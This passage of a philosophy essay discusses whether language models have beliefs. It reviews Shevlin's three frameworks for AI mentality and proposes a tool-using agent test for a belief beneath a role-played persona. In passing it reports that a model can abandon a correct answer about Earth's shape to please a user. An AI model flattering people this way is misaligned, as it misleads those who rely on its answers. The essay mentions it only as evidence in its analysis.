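Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers what kind of thing an assistant's character is. He sets aside consciousness and the question of what gives internal states their content, so he doesn't answer the grounding argument. According to his first framework, "mindless machines", talk of a model's beliefs is false and inappropriate. Its defenders often argue that a model only predicts text. Shevlin replies, much as Millière and Buckner do, that describing a model's calculations doesn't rule out a psychological description.

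Shevlin nevertheless thinks these defenders are right about some mental states. People with aphantasia, who report no mental images, can solve puzzles about rotating objects, but we don't conclude from this that they have images, because having a mental image requires a particular kind of mechanism. Shevlin calls concepts like this "deep" and puts nausea in the same group. He regards belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, which depend much less on what produces the behaviour. A representationalist would say that belief depends more on what produces the behaviour than Shevlin allows, but not on every internal detail, since she too accepts that very different systems could have beliefs.

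The second framework, "mere roleplay", develops a suggestion by Murray Shanahan and his colleagues. On this view, talk of a model's beliefs is useful in the same way as talk of Hamlet's beliefs, and no more literally true. The framework explains some strange behaviour well. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The framework can explain this without supposing that the model believed it owned a blazer.

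Shevlin objects that roleplay normally requires a player. Hamlet's behaviour makes sense because a real author and a real actor have beliefs about what such a man would do, so something must have similar beliefs about what the assistant would do. One reply is that the people who wrote the training text fill this role together, with none of them in charge, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits base models, which drift from one voice to another, but finds it less convincing for current assistants, which keep a steady character while they take in new information and work with other agents.

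In the third framework, which is Shevlin's own, language models are "minimal cognitive agents". They may deserve limited attributions of states like belief and desire, which come in degrees and vary along several dimensions. This fits the behavioural evidence better than a yes-or-no answer. A model can give coherent answers about a patient, yet be unable to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B", and abandon a correct answer about the shape of the Earth to please a friend. That combination would be very odd in a person, but a model's strengths and weaknesses need not go together as a person's do. The framework still leaves open whether the minimal agent is the model, an instance or the assistant's character.

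### A belief beneath a role

An actor playing a blind man doesn't walk off the edge of the stage, because his own belief about where the stage ends guides whatever the script leaves up to him. Wilder asks whether a language model could likewise be an agent with beliefs of its own, apart from its personas, or whether it is a platform that can simulate many agents with different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's experiments don't answer this question, because they varied the reasoning and never assigned the model a role.

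A behavioural test could use an agent with access to real tools. The researchers would tell it to chat with visitors as a man who is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They would also give it a real job that the role doesn't cover, such as posting parcels to the Australian parliament, without providing the address. Three results together would be good evidence of a belief beneath the role:

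- **The job follows the facts.** The agent posts the parcels to Canberra even while it tells visitors that parliament meets in Sydney.
- **The same belief shows in other roles.** A credence that the researchers infer from the agent's choices in one role predicts its choices as a Roman senator or a flat-earther, wherever the role doesn't decide the matter.
- **Evidence changes it.** If the agent reads a credible report that parliament has moved to Melbourne, it posts the next parcels there, and continues to do so in the same conversation after the role has ended. A visitor's insistence that parliament is in Sydney has no such effect.

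Andreas's network would fail this test, because all it could do with an article by a type A author was continue it as such an author would. Even if the careful agent who posts the parcels is just one more character, as a sceptic might say, its view of Canberra would guide the model's choices whatever other character the model was playing, as an actor's beliefs about the stage guide him in every play.

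If the parcels went to Sydney, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have applied the role to the job by mistake. The researchers would have to make the limits of the role clearer and try again. If the parcels still went to Sydney, the test would have revealed no belief about Canberra that the model kept across characters. Each character might still have its own beliefs, or there might be no beliefs at all. To find out which, the researchers would have to return to testing how well a single character's answers and choices fit together.
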